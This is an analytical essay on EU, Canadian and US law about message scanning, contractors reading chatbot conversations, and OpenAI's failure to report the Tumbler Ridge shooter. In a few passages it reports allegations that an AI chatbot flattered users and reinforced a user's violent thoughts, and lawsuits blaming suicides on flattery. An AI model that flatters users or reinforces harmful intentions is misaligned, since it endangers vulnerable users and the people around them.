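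More than 300 researchers signed an open letter against the Commission's draft in July 2023. They pointed out that someone can alter an illegal picture slightly so that hash matching misses it, or construct a harmless picture that triggers a match. They did not expect anyone to build a reliable and secure system for scanning on users' devices within the next 10 to 20 years. Users could also avoid the scan by encrypting a file with a separate program before sending it.

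The Council dropped compulsory scanning, which addressed the most serious of these objections, but researchers have continued to protest. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that, before the ambassadors met on 2 December, nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists signed a new open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

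The security argument against scanning is weaker for ordinary webmail, which the provider can already read. Critics of scanning webmail mainly argue that it makes errors and violates users' right to confidentiality.

### What courts have said about general monitoring

In disputes over confidentiality, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has applied the Charter's tests of essence and proportionality mainly to communications records. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down as disproportionate a directive that made companies keep records of everyone's calls and internet use. It held that the directive did not damage the essence of the right to privacy, because it did not cover the content of communications. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that a law giving public authorities general access to content does damage that essence. No aim can justify such a law, even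 one as important as protecting children.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) dealt with software that analyses everyone's traffic and location data. A state may require companies to run this analysis only if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The measure must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. In 2022, in a case that arose from an Irish murder conviction, the court added that even particularly serious crime does not count as a threat to national security.

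The Council's Legal Service applied these judgments to the Commission's draft in April 2023. It reasoned that if states may not require companies to analyse everyone's traffic data to fight crime, the court is unlikely to let states make them search message content for that purpose. It saw a serious risk that detection orders would be disproportionate and damage the essence of the right to privacy. The EU's data protection authorities had warned in July 2022 that the draft could lead in practice to general scanning of almost all electronic communications. They also considered searches of private messages for new material and grooming too intrusive and too prone to error.

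Supporters of scanning can also point to *K.U. v Finland*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a human rights treaty separate from EU law. Someone had posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law prevented police from obtaining the poster's identity from the internet provider. The court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life.

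The Court of Justice referred to this duty in *La Quadrature du Net*, which allowed states to make companies keep everyone's internet addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime. One reason was that an address may be the only way to trace someone who shares abuse images. However, an internet address reveals much less than a message does, and in the Finnish case police already knew of a specific offence and only needed to find the offender. Neither judgment allows a search of everyone's messages to discover whether anyone has committed an offence.

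The European Court of Human Rights has been more tolerant of mass surveillance than the EU Court of Justice. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk for national security, but required independent authorisation at the start and supervision throughout.

The European Court of Human Rights was stricter about encryption in *Podchasov v Russia* (2024). Russian law required the messenger Telegram to help the security services decrypt messages. The court found this disproportionate because Telegram could not weaken its end-to-end encryption for a few suspects without weakening it for everyone. The judgment does not settle whether client-side scanning is permissible, since such scanning needs no key to the encrypted message. But an order to install scanning software on every user's phone would raise a similar problem because it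 would also affect people who are not under suspicion.

### Why voluntary scanning is harder to judge

The judgments against general monitoring all concern monitoring that states did themselves or required companies to do. With voluntary scanning, the company decides whether to scan. The Charter binds EU institutions and member states but generally not private companies. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, forbids authorities to impose a general duty to monitor users but does not forbid companies to monitor on their own initiative. Police receive only what the company reports, so defenders of voluntary scanning can argue that no public authority has the general access to content that the court condemned in *Schrems*.

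Opponents reply that legislators are responsible for the interference, because companies could not lawfully scan private messages unless legislators had lifted the prohibition. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU institutions on privacy, said in 2020 that even voluntary scanning by private companies interferes with users' rights. The legislators accept this in the interim regulation.

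The Council's lawyers appear to apply the same reasoning to voluntary scanning. According to Meister's leaked minutes, they objected to the Cypriot compromise in June because it still involved a general search of private communications, but they saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

The opponents are probably right that the Charter applies to a law that permits scanning. It is less clear how a court would assess whether such a law is proportionate. If a company challenged a detection order, judges could examine the evidence of risk, the part of the service the order covered and how long it lasted. When companies scan by choice, there is no order to examine, and each company decides for itself how many users to scan and which permitted tools to use.

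Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court. The case law gives her good reason to expect this but does not guarantee it. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft points out that the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning does not clearly establish whether the scanning is proportionate.

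## What EU law says when an AI company reads conversations

A messaging company in the EU needs an exemption from the confidentiality rule before it may search its users' messages. An AI company whose staff read chatbot conversations probably doesn't need one, because lawmakers wrote that rule for messages between people. The GDPR applies instead, and it requires the company to justify each purpose for which it reads a conversation, tell users about that purpose, and delete the text when the company no longer needs it.

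### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

On 14 September 2026 the US technology outlet 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, under the codename Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors rate the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve them, and sometimes read whole conversations. They check whether a reply answers the question and mark down flattery, condescension and emojis, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times, 2026), which summarises the 404 Media report. They are not looking for crimes, and the project is separate from the safety teams that look for threats and self-harm.

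Reviewers do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used it for and where they may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Such a summary could identify someone without a name, for example if the user is the only vet in a small town and has asked about a rare illness.

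OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the reviewers see a chat. On its page about the model, the company warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI also acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. The company did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after the article was published.

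Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review, as OpenAI does. According to Constantin, it told 404 Media that it does so only for users who switch the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

Two ChatGPT users have since brought a proposed class action in the United States, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them and let strangers review millions of chats without consent. OpenAI does not dispute that people review chats, but the claims about deception, consent and the number of chats remain allegations.

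In August, before the 404 Media report, OpenAI argued in a separate privacy case that the plaintiff had accepted its terms and privacy policy, which included notice that prompts "may be disclosed to third parties" (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). This consent argument would face more difficulty in Europe, but the first question there is which law applies.

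### Whether a chatbot is a communications service

The ePrivacy Directive's ban on interception applies to messaging apps because the European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's 2018 telecoms law, counts them as interpersonal communications services. Article 2(5) defines these as services "normally provided for remuneration" that enable "direct interpersonal and interactive exchange of information" over electronic networks "between a finite number of persons". The people who start or join the communication must "determine its recipient(s)". The definition excludes services that allow such exchanges "merely as a minor ancillary feature that is intrinsically linked to another service".

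No EU court or regulator appears to have decided whether a chatbot fits this definition, and scholars have not settled the question. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) writes that the law treats a chatbot conversation as an ordinary record, without the protection the same words would have if said to a doctor. But that study is mainly about US law and how conversations can leave the user's control.

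The better reading is that an ordinary one-to-one chatbot such as ChatGPT falls outside the definition, because only one person takes part in the exchange. The Code's recitals describe communication between natural persons and exclude exchanges between machines.

The recitals also include communications with companies if a natural person is involved on at least one side. This fits a customer who emails a shop, where an email provider carries the message from one to the other. There is a reasonable argument that it also covers ChatGPT, whose users are natural persons writing to a system that a company runs, but OpenAI does not carry their messages to anyone else. A contractor who reads the chat later is not a recipient in the Code's sense, since the user did not choose the contractor and cannot get an answer from them.

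The Digital Markets Act, the EU law that regulates the largest technology platforms, also supports the narrower reading. It lists virtual assistants and interpersonal communications services as separate categories. A service could belong to both, but the list suggests that lawmakers did not think of talking to an assistant as a kind of messaging.

The Code also covers services that mainly transmit signals, such as telephone networks. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that sending messages over the internet did not by itself make Gmail such a service. The argument for including ChatGPT is even weaker, since it does not deliver messages between people.

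OpenAI's group chats, by contrast, meet the main parts of the definition. Introduced in November 2025, they let up to 20 people talk to one another and to ChatGPT. The participants are finite in number, choose who joins, and can answer each other. OpenAI could argue that the group function is exempt as a minor extra to the chatbot, but the recitals limit that exemption to exceptional cases in which, for objective technical reasons, people cannot use the chat without the main service. The usual example is a chat channel in an online game.

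If group chats are covered, OpenAI needs the consent of everyone concerned, or a national law, to screen their messages to each other for threats or fraud. The interim regulation would permit screening only for child sexual abuse. Participants who invite ChatGPT into a group presumably agree to let it process their messages in order to reply, but that doesn't mean they agree to let a contractor read them.

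WhatsApp is plainly a communications service when it carries a message to another person, but a message to Meta AI, the assistant built into the app, goes to Meta itself. The European Commission already treats parts of WhatsApp differently. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp a very large online platform because of Channels, its public broadcasting feature, but left private messaging out of the designation. If the ban on interception were applied the same way, it would cover messages between people but not a one-to-one conversation with Meta AI.

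If the writer pastes the sister's reply into Meta AI, Meta receives her words without her agreement. The ePrivacy Directive does not clearly prevent this, because it bars outsiders from intercepting a message but does not stop the recipient from sharing it. She therefore has to rely on the GDPR.

So only the GDPR applies to one-to-one chatbots, as it did to webmail until December 2020. An AI company does not need the interim regulation to scan conversations, but the regulation's limits don't protect its users either. The company may look for any kind of misconduct and use software to work out what a conversation is about. The user's internet provider still may not intercept the conversation on its way to the company.

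### The legal ground for reading a chat

The GDPR protects a conversation log whenever it relates to someone who can be identified, including people the user merely mentions. If a user writes about their brother, for example, the brother also has rights over that remark. OpenAI remains responsible when it uses contractors. If they follow OpenAI's instructions, their contract must require them to do only what OpenAI instructs and to keep the material confidential. OpenAI also needs additional safeguards if it sends Europeans' chats to contractors outside the EU.

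Article 6 of the GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses personal data. OpenAI can rely on its contract with the user when it processes a chat to write a reply. It would normally rely on its legitimate interests to screen for misuse, and it could rely on a person's vital interests to help them when their life is in danger. None of these grounds automatically allows a contractor to read the same chat to make the chatbot flatter users less.

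Legitimate interests are also the most plausible legal ground for reading conversations. The company must have a lawful interest, the reading must be necessary for it, and the users' interests must not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that AI developers can in principle rely on this ground. Authorities have to judge each case, partly by what users can reasonably expect.

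OpenAI can cite a serious interest. Cox notes that several lawsuits partly blame suicides on an earlier ChatGPT model that was too flattering, and the contractors are training ChatGPT to flatter less. People are probably better than software at noticing some kinds of flattery. Letting users opt out of model improvement also counts in OpenAI's favour.

The second condition, necessity, is harder to meet. If Anthropic reviews only the chats of users who switched the setting on, OpenAI has to explain why it cannot do the same or pay volunteers for their conversations. It could answer that volunteers behave differently from ordinary users, and that the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may be the least likely to volunteer. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI would need evidence for it.

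The memory summaries need their own justification, because the GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires. A reviewer may need the summary to judge a reply that draws on the user's past chats, but probably doesn't need it to count emojis.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests when Meta combined data about them from several services and other websites. It cited the scale of the processing and what users could expect. The case did not involve reading chats, so it does not settle whether an AI company may do so, but it weakens the case of a company that relies on product improvement alone as its justification.

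The argument about consent that OpenAI has made in the United States would probably fail under the GDPR. Consent must be specific and informed, and the user must give it by a clear affirmative act. A company that asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters must set the request apart. A user who accepts general terms to open an account has not given this kind of consent to contractors reading their chats.

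### What users have to be told

When a company collects people's data, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell them what it will use the data for, on what legal ground, how long it will keep the data, and who will receive it. The company may name categories of recipients instead of each contractor. The information must be clear and easy to find.

The Court of Justice strengthened this duty in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). An EU banking agency had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The agency had not told the people who commented about Deloitte. The court held that the duty to inform applies when the organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation, not the recipient, can identify the people. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the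 relevant rules are nearly the same as the GDPR's.

OpenAI therefore cannot excuse a failure to inform users by pointing out that contractors see no usernames. The judgment establishes that OpenAI had to inform users, but not whether its policy and help page did so well enough, so Constantin goes a little too far in saying that this settles "the part that matters".

OpenAI can say that its policy mentions model improvement and names a category of recipients, "trusted service providers". Its critics can reply that few readers would understand from this that a stranger may read an entire conversation. In their transparency guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities cite "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of poor practice because it is too vague. OpenAI's wording is more specific, though less plain than Gemini's notice. A short warning beside the text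 box would remove most of the doubt.

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal ground, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The decision dealt mainly with how the company had trained and launched ChatGPT, so it offers little guidance on contractors. No authority appears to have ruled on Project Lily. Because OpenAI now serves Europeans through its Irish subsidiary, the Irish Data Protection Commission would normally lead an investigation.

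### Health, sex, religion and politics

Article 9 of the GDPR is OpenAI's biggest legal difficulty. It prohibits processing data about someone's health, sex life, religion, political opinions and certain other matters unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. The main exception for a commercial chatbot is explicit consent, which requires more than leaving a setting switched on.

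Such data are common in chats. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and nearly half said they had discussed health topics with a chatbot. More than a third had discussed their finances, which Article 9 does not cover. 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave to email. The sample is small and American, but Europeans probably discuss their health with chatbots too.

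The Court of Justice reads Article 9 broadly. It has held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. In the Meta case, it held that one sensitive item can bring a whole set of data under the ban if the company collects the set without separating the items. A company could therefore need a user's explicit consent before a contractor reads a chat about a recipe in which the user mentions having diabetes.

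Some case law favours AI companies, however. In 2019 the court accepted that a search engine need not check every page for sensitive data in advance and must act within its responsibilities and capabilities. In May 2025 a German appeal court allowed Meta to train AI on adult users' public posts, partly because Meta was not targeting sensitive data. Both cases concerned material that was already public. People who describe an illness to a chatbot have not made that information public, and OpenAI knows that users share such details. Under current case law, OpenAI would be safer asking for explicit consent than relying on a filter that it admits is imperfect.

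Safety screening has the same problem, because a model that looks for signs of suicide processes health data about everyone it flags. The vital-interests exception covers only people who are physically or legally unable to consent, so it fits an emergency much better than routine screening of every chat. Strict enforcement of Article 9 could make useful safety checks unlawful along with doubtful ones, unless lawmakers or courts find another exception.

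### How long the company may keep a log

The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for chat logs. Article 5 allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and the company must be able to show why it chose that period. Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats for two years and their scores for seven. Both periods would exceed the interim regulation's 12-month limit if it applied. Under the GDPR, Anthropic could defend these periods, perhaps by showing that banned users often come back after a year, but it would struggle to justify keeping a chat it knew its software had flagged by mistake.

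Users can ask for erasure, but deleting a chat from the history may not erase everything derived from it. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that chatbot apps can store past prompts and replies in a mathematical form that lets the system find relevant facts later, and that this data can be hard to delete. Developers may also log hidden intermediate steps, including personal facts the system retrieved while preparing a reply. If those records relate to an identifiable user, the GDPR applies to them too.

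OpenAI does not apply its 30-day deletion rule to chats it has stripped of identifying details. If a chat still identifies its writer after this filtering, it remains personal data under EU law, and the company needs a reason to keep it.

### The Digital Services Act and threats to life

Two rules in the Digital Services Act could affect chatbots. Article 8 bans general monitoring duties, but the ban covers only online intermediaries. Article 18 requires hosting services to tell the police promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

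Both articles apply only to hosting services, and the Act does not say whether chatbots are hosting services. A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT does this with uploaded files and saved prompts, but OpenAI's model produces the replies. The better view is that OpenAI hosts what the user supplies and stores in the account, while the replies are OpenAI's own content. On that view, Article 18 would apply to a threat that a user typed. But a court could decide that storage is only incidental to producing answers, in which case neither article would apply to ordinary chats.

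If ChatGPT were not an intermediary, OpenAI would be free of a duty but would also lose a protection, because a government could then order it to monitor every conversation without breaching Article 8. The Charter would still limit such an order.

Article 18 applies once a host is aware of a threat, but it does not require the host to search for threats. A human reviewer reading a credible plan to kill someone would probably be enough to make the host aware. It is less clear whether a high classifier score is enough if nobody has looked at it. Even a Project Lily contractor who came across a threat while rating the chatbot's tone could trigger the duty, so OpenAI has good reason to give reviewers a way to alert its safety teams. The remark about the brother and the car would not create a reasonable suspicion. AI companies also have their own thresholds for reporting users to the police, which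 may differ from Article 18's.

The Act applies more clearly to ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. The Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" once it reaches 45 million, and in early 2026 it was still assessing ChatGPT. A designated company must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and undergo independent audits. Designation alone would not determine whether saved chats are hosted content or when staff may read them.

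### Chatbots in the draft CSA Regulation

The Commission's 2022 draft of the CSA Regulation does not mention AI chatbots. It covers hosting services, interpersonal communications services, app stores and internet access providers, so a chatbot would be covered only if it fit one of those categories. A one-to-one chatbot could qualify as a hosting service by storing uploaded images and prompts. Its provider would then have the same duties as a messaging company to assess risks and report abuse.

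Group chats with an AI would fall under the draft more easily than under the Code. The Commission's draft covers services in which messaging is only a minor ancillary feature, so OpenAI could not avoid the rules by calling its group function an extra. Under the 2022 version, an authority could have sought a detection order for such a group chat, but it could have sought one for a one-to-one conversation only if ChatGPT counted as a hosting service.

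## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: a user who was not reported

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same user, an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, killed eight people. According to The Logic, Canadian ministers began to talk publicly about regulating chatbots after they learned of the earlier conversations. Families of the victims are suing OpenAI.

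### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In a letter of 26 February 2026 to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that software had detected the account and people had then reviewed it (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, the reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but "based on what we could see at that time" they did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referring the case to the police.

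O'Leary did not mention that OpenAI's staff had disagreed. Mother Jones (2026), following earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes employees debating whether to notify the police before the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson PC, the law firm whose founder leads the families' case, summarized press reports in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. According to that summary, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral. One of the families' complaints alleges that the safety team urged management to call the police.

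The decision is hard to judge because OpenAI has not published the conversations. In September 2026 Mother Jones described what it presented as exchanges between the shooter and ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine did not describe its sources, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the details shocked her.

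After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then told the police about it.

On the day of the attack, she took two guns from her home and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (The New York Times, 2026) before killing herself. OpenAI first contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the shooting.

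Nobody can know whether reporting the shooter when OpenAI banned her account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, would have prevented it. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, police had dealt with her several times before the attack, and the authorities had detained her under the Mental Health Act more than once. Officers who knew that history might have taken the chats more seriously than a reviewer who saw only the text, or they might have treated the report as one more episode in a long series.

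### How a conversation gets from a classifier to the police

OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety*, a post of 28 April 2026. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and "reasoning models", which are language models that work through a problem before answering.

When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the flagged material and the conversation around it, and considers any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for closer review. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

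Staff investigate a small number of cases in more detail, using structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. It does not need a judge's approval to do this, and the appeal process it describes is for enforcement measures such as a ban. A user who keeps the account may never learn that OpenAI contacted the police.

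OpenAI has not said how many reviewers it employs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. If that is right, the way the software ranks its flags matters a great deal, because reviewers can only refer conversations they have opened.

OpenAI has changed the wording of its threshold for referring users to the police. In August 2025, two months after the ban, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it wrote that it does notify the police, and it no longer specified serious physical harm. It also accepted that a user might pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. These are public summaries,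 and the internal criteria may be more exact.

Both versions require the danger to be imminent, which is hard to combine with banning the user. A therapist who thinks a patient is dangerous but not about to act can see the patient again next week. Once OpenAI closes an account, it can't see whether the danger is growing unless it catches the person using a new one. So in June 2025 its reviewers were probably making their last decision about this user, but they applied a test meant for emergencies.

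The reporting duty in the EU's Digital Services Act has a lower threshold, because the suspected crime does not have to be imminent. It is uncertain whether that duty applies to ChatGPT. If it does, OpenAI could not justify failing to report a European user just by showing that an attack was not imminent.

### Why OpenAI treats self-harm differently

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". It has since said that ChatGPT directs people to crisis lines and, in the most serious cases, urges them to seek emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact to receive such alerts.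 The April post does not repeat the exception for self-harm, but it mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

The number of people involved may be another reason for the exception. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its users expressed suicidal intent in a given week, which Platformer calculated as 1.2 million people. No police force could visit them all, and many would probably stop confiding in ChatGPT if they expected the police to come.

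The better justification for the difference is that when a user talks about hurting someone else, another person is in danger and has not agreed to the risk. Privacy alone can't explain it, because that conversation is just as private as one about self-harm. But the two kinds of case overlap. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a history of mental health detentions and died by suicide after the attack. A reviewer who sees despair and violence in the same chat has to decide which set of rules applies, and OpenAI has not explained how.

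### Child abuse material

OpenAI has much less discretion over child abuse material. US law requires online providers to report apparent abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house, once they know about it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a 2025 article in the Khaleej Times, described OpenAI as looking for such material "as required by law". This is slightly wrong, because the law expressly does not require companies to search for it.

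OpenAI searches for child sexual abuse material anyway. OpenAI says it assesses text, images and audio in real time and uses a classifier made by the child-protection group Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. In November 2026 it also released a detection tool and guidance for developers, along with support for police investigators, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

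OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, according to its transparency page. That was over two-thirds more than the 75,027 it sent in the same months of 2025.

The figures count reports, and the number of users reported could be much lower. OpenAI says it may report the same user or image more than once, and that it files extra reports when it has more information about a very serious case, such as ongoing abuse. A report may include details about the user and the child as well as the material. The totals don't show whether the rise reflects more abuse, more users or better detection.

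OpenAI sends far more reports about child abuse than about violence, and the law is only part of the reason. An abuse image is usually illegal in itself, so a reviewer can often identify the offence by looking at it. A description of a shooting could be a plan, a story or a question about the news, so the company has to guess what the writer will do.

### What OpenAI changed after the shooting

O'Leary told Solomon that under its current rules OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025. Her letter suggests that OpenAI had changed some of those rules before the shooting. She wrote that the company had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", and the attack took place 16 days before her letter. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old criteria. Such a review might have identified the Tumbler Ridge account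 before the attack.

Her new promises included a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the scores at which software flags possible violence. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town to apologise for not alerting the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

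OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT responds. When a user opens a new chat, ChatGPT can use short "safety summaries" of worrying remarks from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes about the user.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries were involved or how many cases led to charges. So the number can't show whether OpenAI reports more people than it did before the shooting, or how often its reports are right.

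Referrals are rare. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Two hundred referrals in three months is about 15 a week, or roughly one for every 4.5 million of those users over the whole quarter. The 200 referrals still far outnumber the 28 emergency requests for user data that OpenAI received from governments in the first half of the year. So when OpenAI gives the police information about an urgent danger, it has probably found the danger itself in most cases.

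OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

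The referral may have saved the child's life, but the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty. The lawyer also argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether he raised the violent ideas himself or was responding to ChatGPT's suggestions.

The October announcement also described milder measures than a ban or a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not promised to include a breakdown of its referrals.

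### The argument that over-reporting harms young people

After the shooting, OpenAI defended its caution by warning that too many referrals could do harm. It told the Globe and Mail that a young person could suffer "distress" if officers turned up unannounced. It also said "over-enforcement" could invade privacy (Shankar, *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting*).

The argument that reporting a user can cause distress deserves serious consideration, even though distress seems a weak reason beside eight deaths. Teenagers say violent things they don't mean, and some write violent fiction. A police visit can frighten a family and leave a record, and it can become dangerous if the young person is in a mental health crisis. Others who hear about such visits may stop telling people or chatbots about thoughts that scare them. If OpenAI wrongly reported children, their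 families would have a grievance too, though far fewer people would hear about it.

The argument is much weaker against reporting an account that several trained employees had read, and that some of them wanted to report, than against reporting every alarming remark. OpenAI could also have reduced the distress without keeping silent, for example by passing the case to a police unit that works with mental health staff. The company also had a commercial reason to be cautious, since customers may leave a chatbot provider known for reporting users to the police. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason not to let the company weigh the two risks alone.

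Tim Marple, who once worked in the OpenAI division that looks for threats, told NPR that the case showed the "moral hazard" of leaving authority over safety with a company like OpenAI (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). He wants laws that make reporting compulsory.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada has come closest to such a law. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to oversee social media and chatbots. Section 17 of Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

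This threshold is well below OpenAI's, because it requires only grounds to suspect a risk, and the danger need not be imminent. On the public facts, the Tumbler Ridge account might well have met it. But section 17 provides for guidelines on what companies should do, so it does not by itself make reporting compulsory. A separate part of the bill would require chatbot companies to take emergency measures in a crisis, and regulations could specify those measures.

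Section 11 of the bill exempts private messaging on social media from the duties it creates, but does not mention chatbots. If the writer from the opening example sent "I could kill my brother for this" to a sister as a direct message, the duties would not cover it. The same sentence typed into ChatGPT could be covered, although it would hardly give anyone reasonable grounds to suspect a killing.

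Under section 12, the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, though regulations could require technology that blocks uploads of child abuse material. Like the US law on abuse images, the bill mainly covers what a company does after it finds something, so a company that doesn't look has little to report.

An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions, which a Canadian civil liberties group republished, argues that vague duties and large penalties would still push companies to monitor more chats and disclose more of them to the police. Fines for offences under the bill could reach 5 per cent of worldwide revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The argument has merit, since a company has more to fear from missing one killer than from making many needless reports. The Commission would have to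 consider privacy and freedom of expression when it wrote the guidelines, and it could reduce the pressure by also stating when a company should not report.

Others doubt that a reporting law is the right remedy. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University argues that the answer cannot simply be to make companies monitor and report private conversations. It wants rules on how companies design chatbots. Better design might have prevented some of the conversations, but reviewers would still have to decide what to do about frightening ones.

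The bill is a long way from taking effect. By early November, members of the House of Commons had debated it for three days and committee hearings had not begun, according to Geist, a Canadian law professor. If it passes, the government must still set up the Commission and decide how many users a chatbot needs before the law covers it.

### United States law and the lawsuits

The best-known US chatbot laws, passed by California and New York in 2025, require operators of companion chatbots to direct suicidal users to crisis services, but not to tell the police about threats of violence. Congress does not appear to have required such reports either. American courts may decide what OpenAI owed the victims before any legislature does.

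Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more lawsuits in early September. On 21 September British Columbia announced its own suit in California. Sharma said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI had told the police about both accounts, but the police were investigating a crime, whereas the province is suing the company.

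The families' main claims are that OpenAI was negligent, because it knew enough in June 2025 to call the police, and that GPT-4o, the model the shooter used, was a defective product. They argue that the model reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them or directing the user to help.

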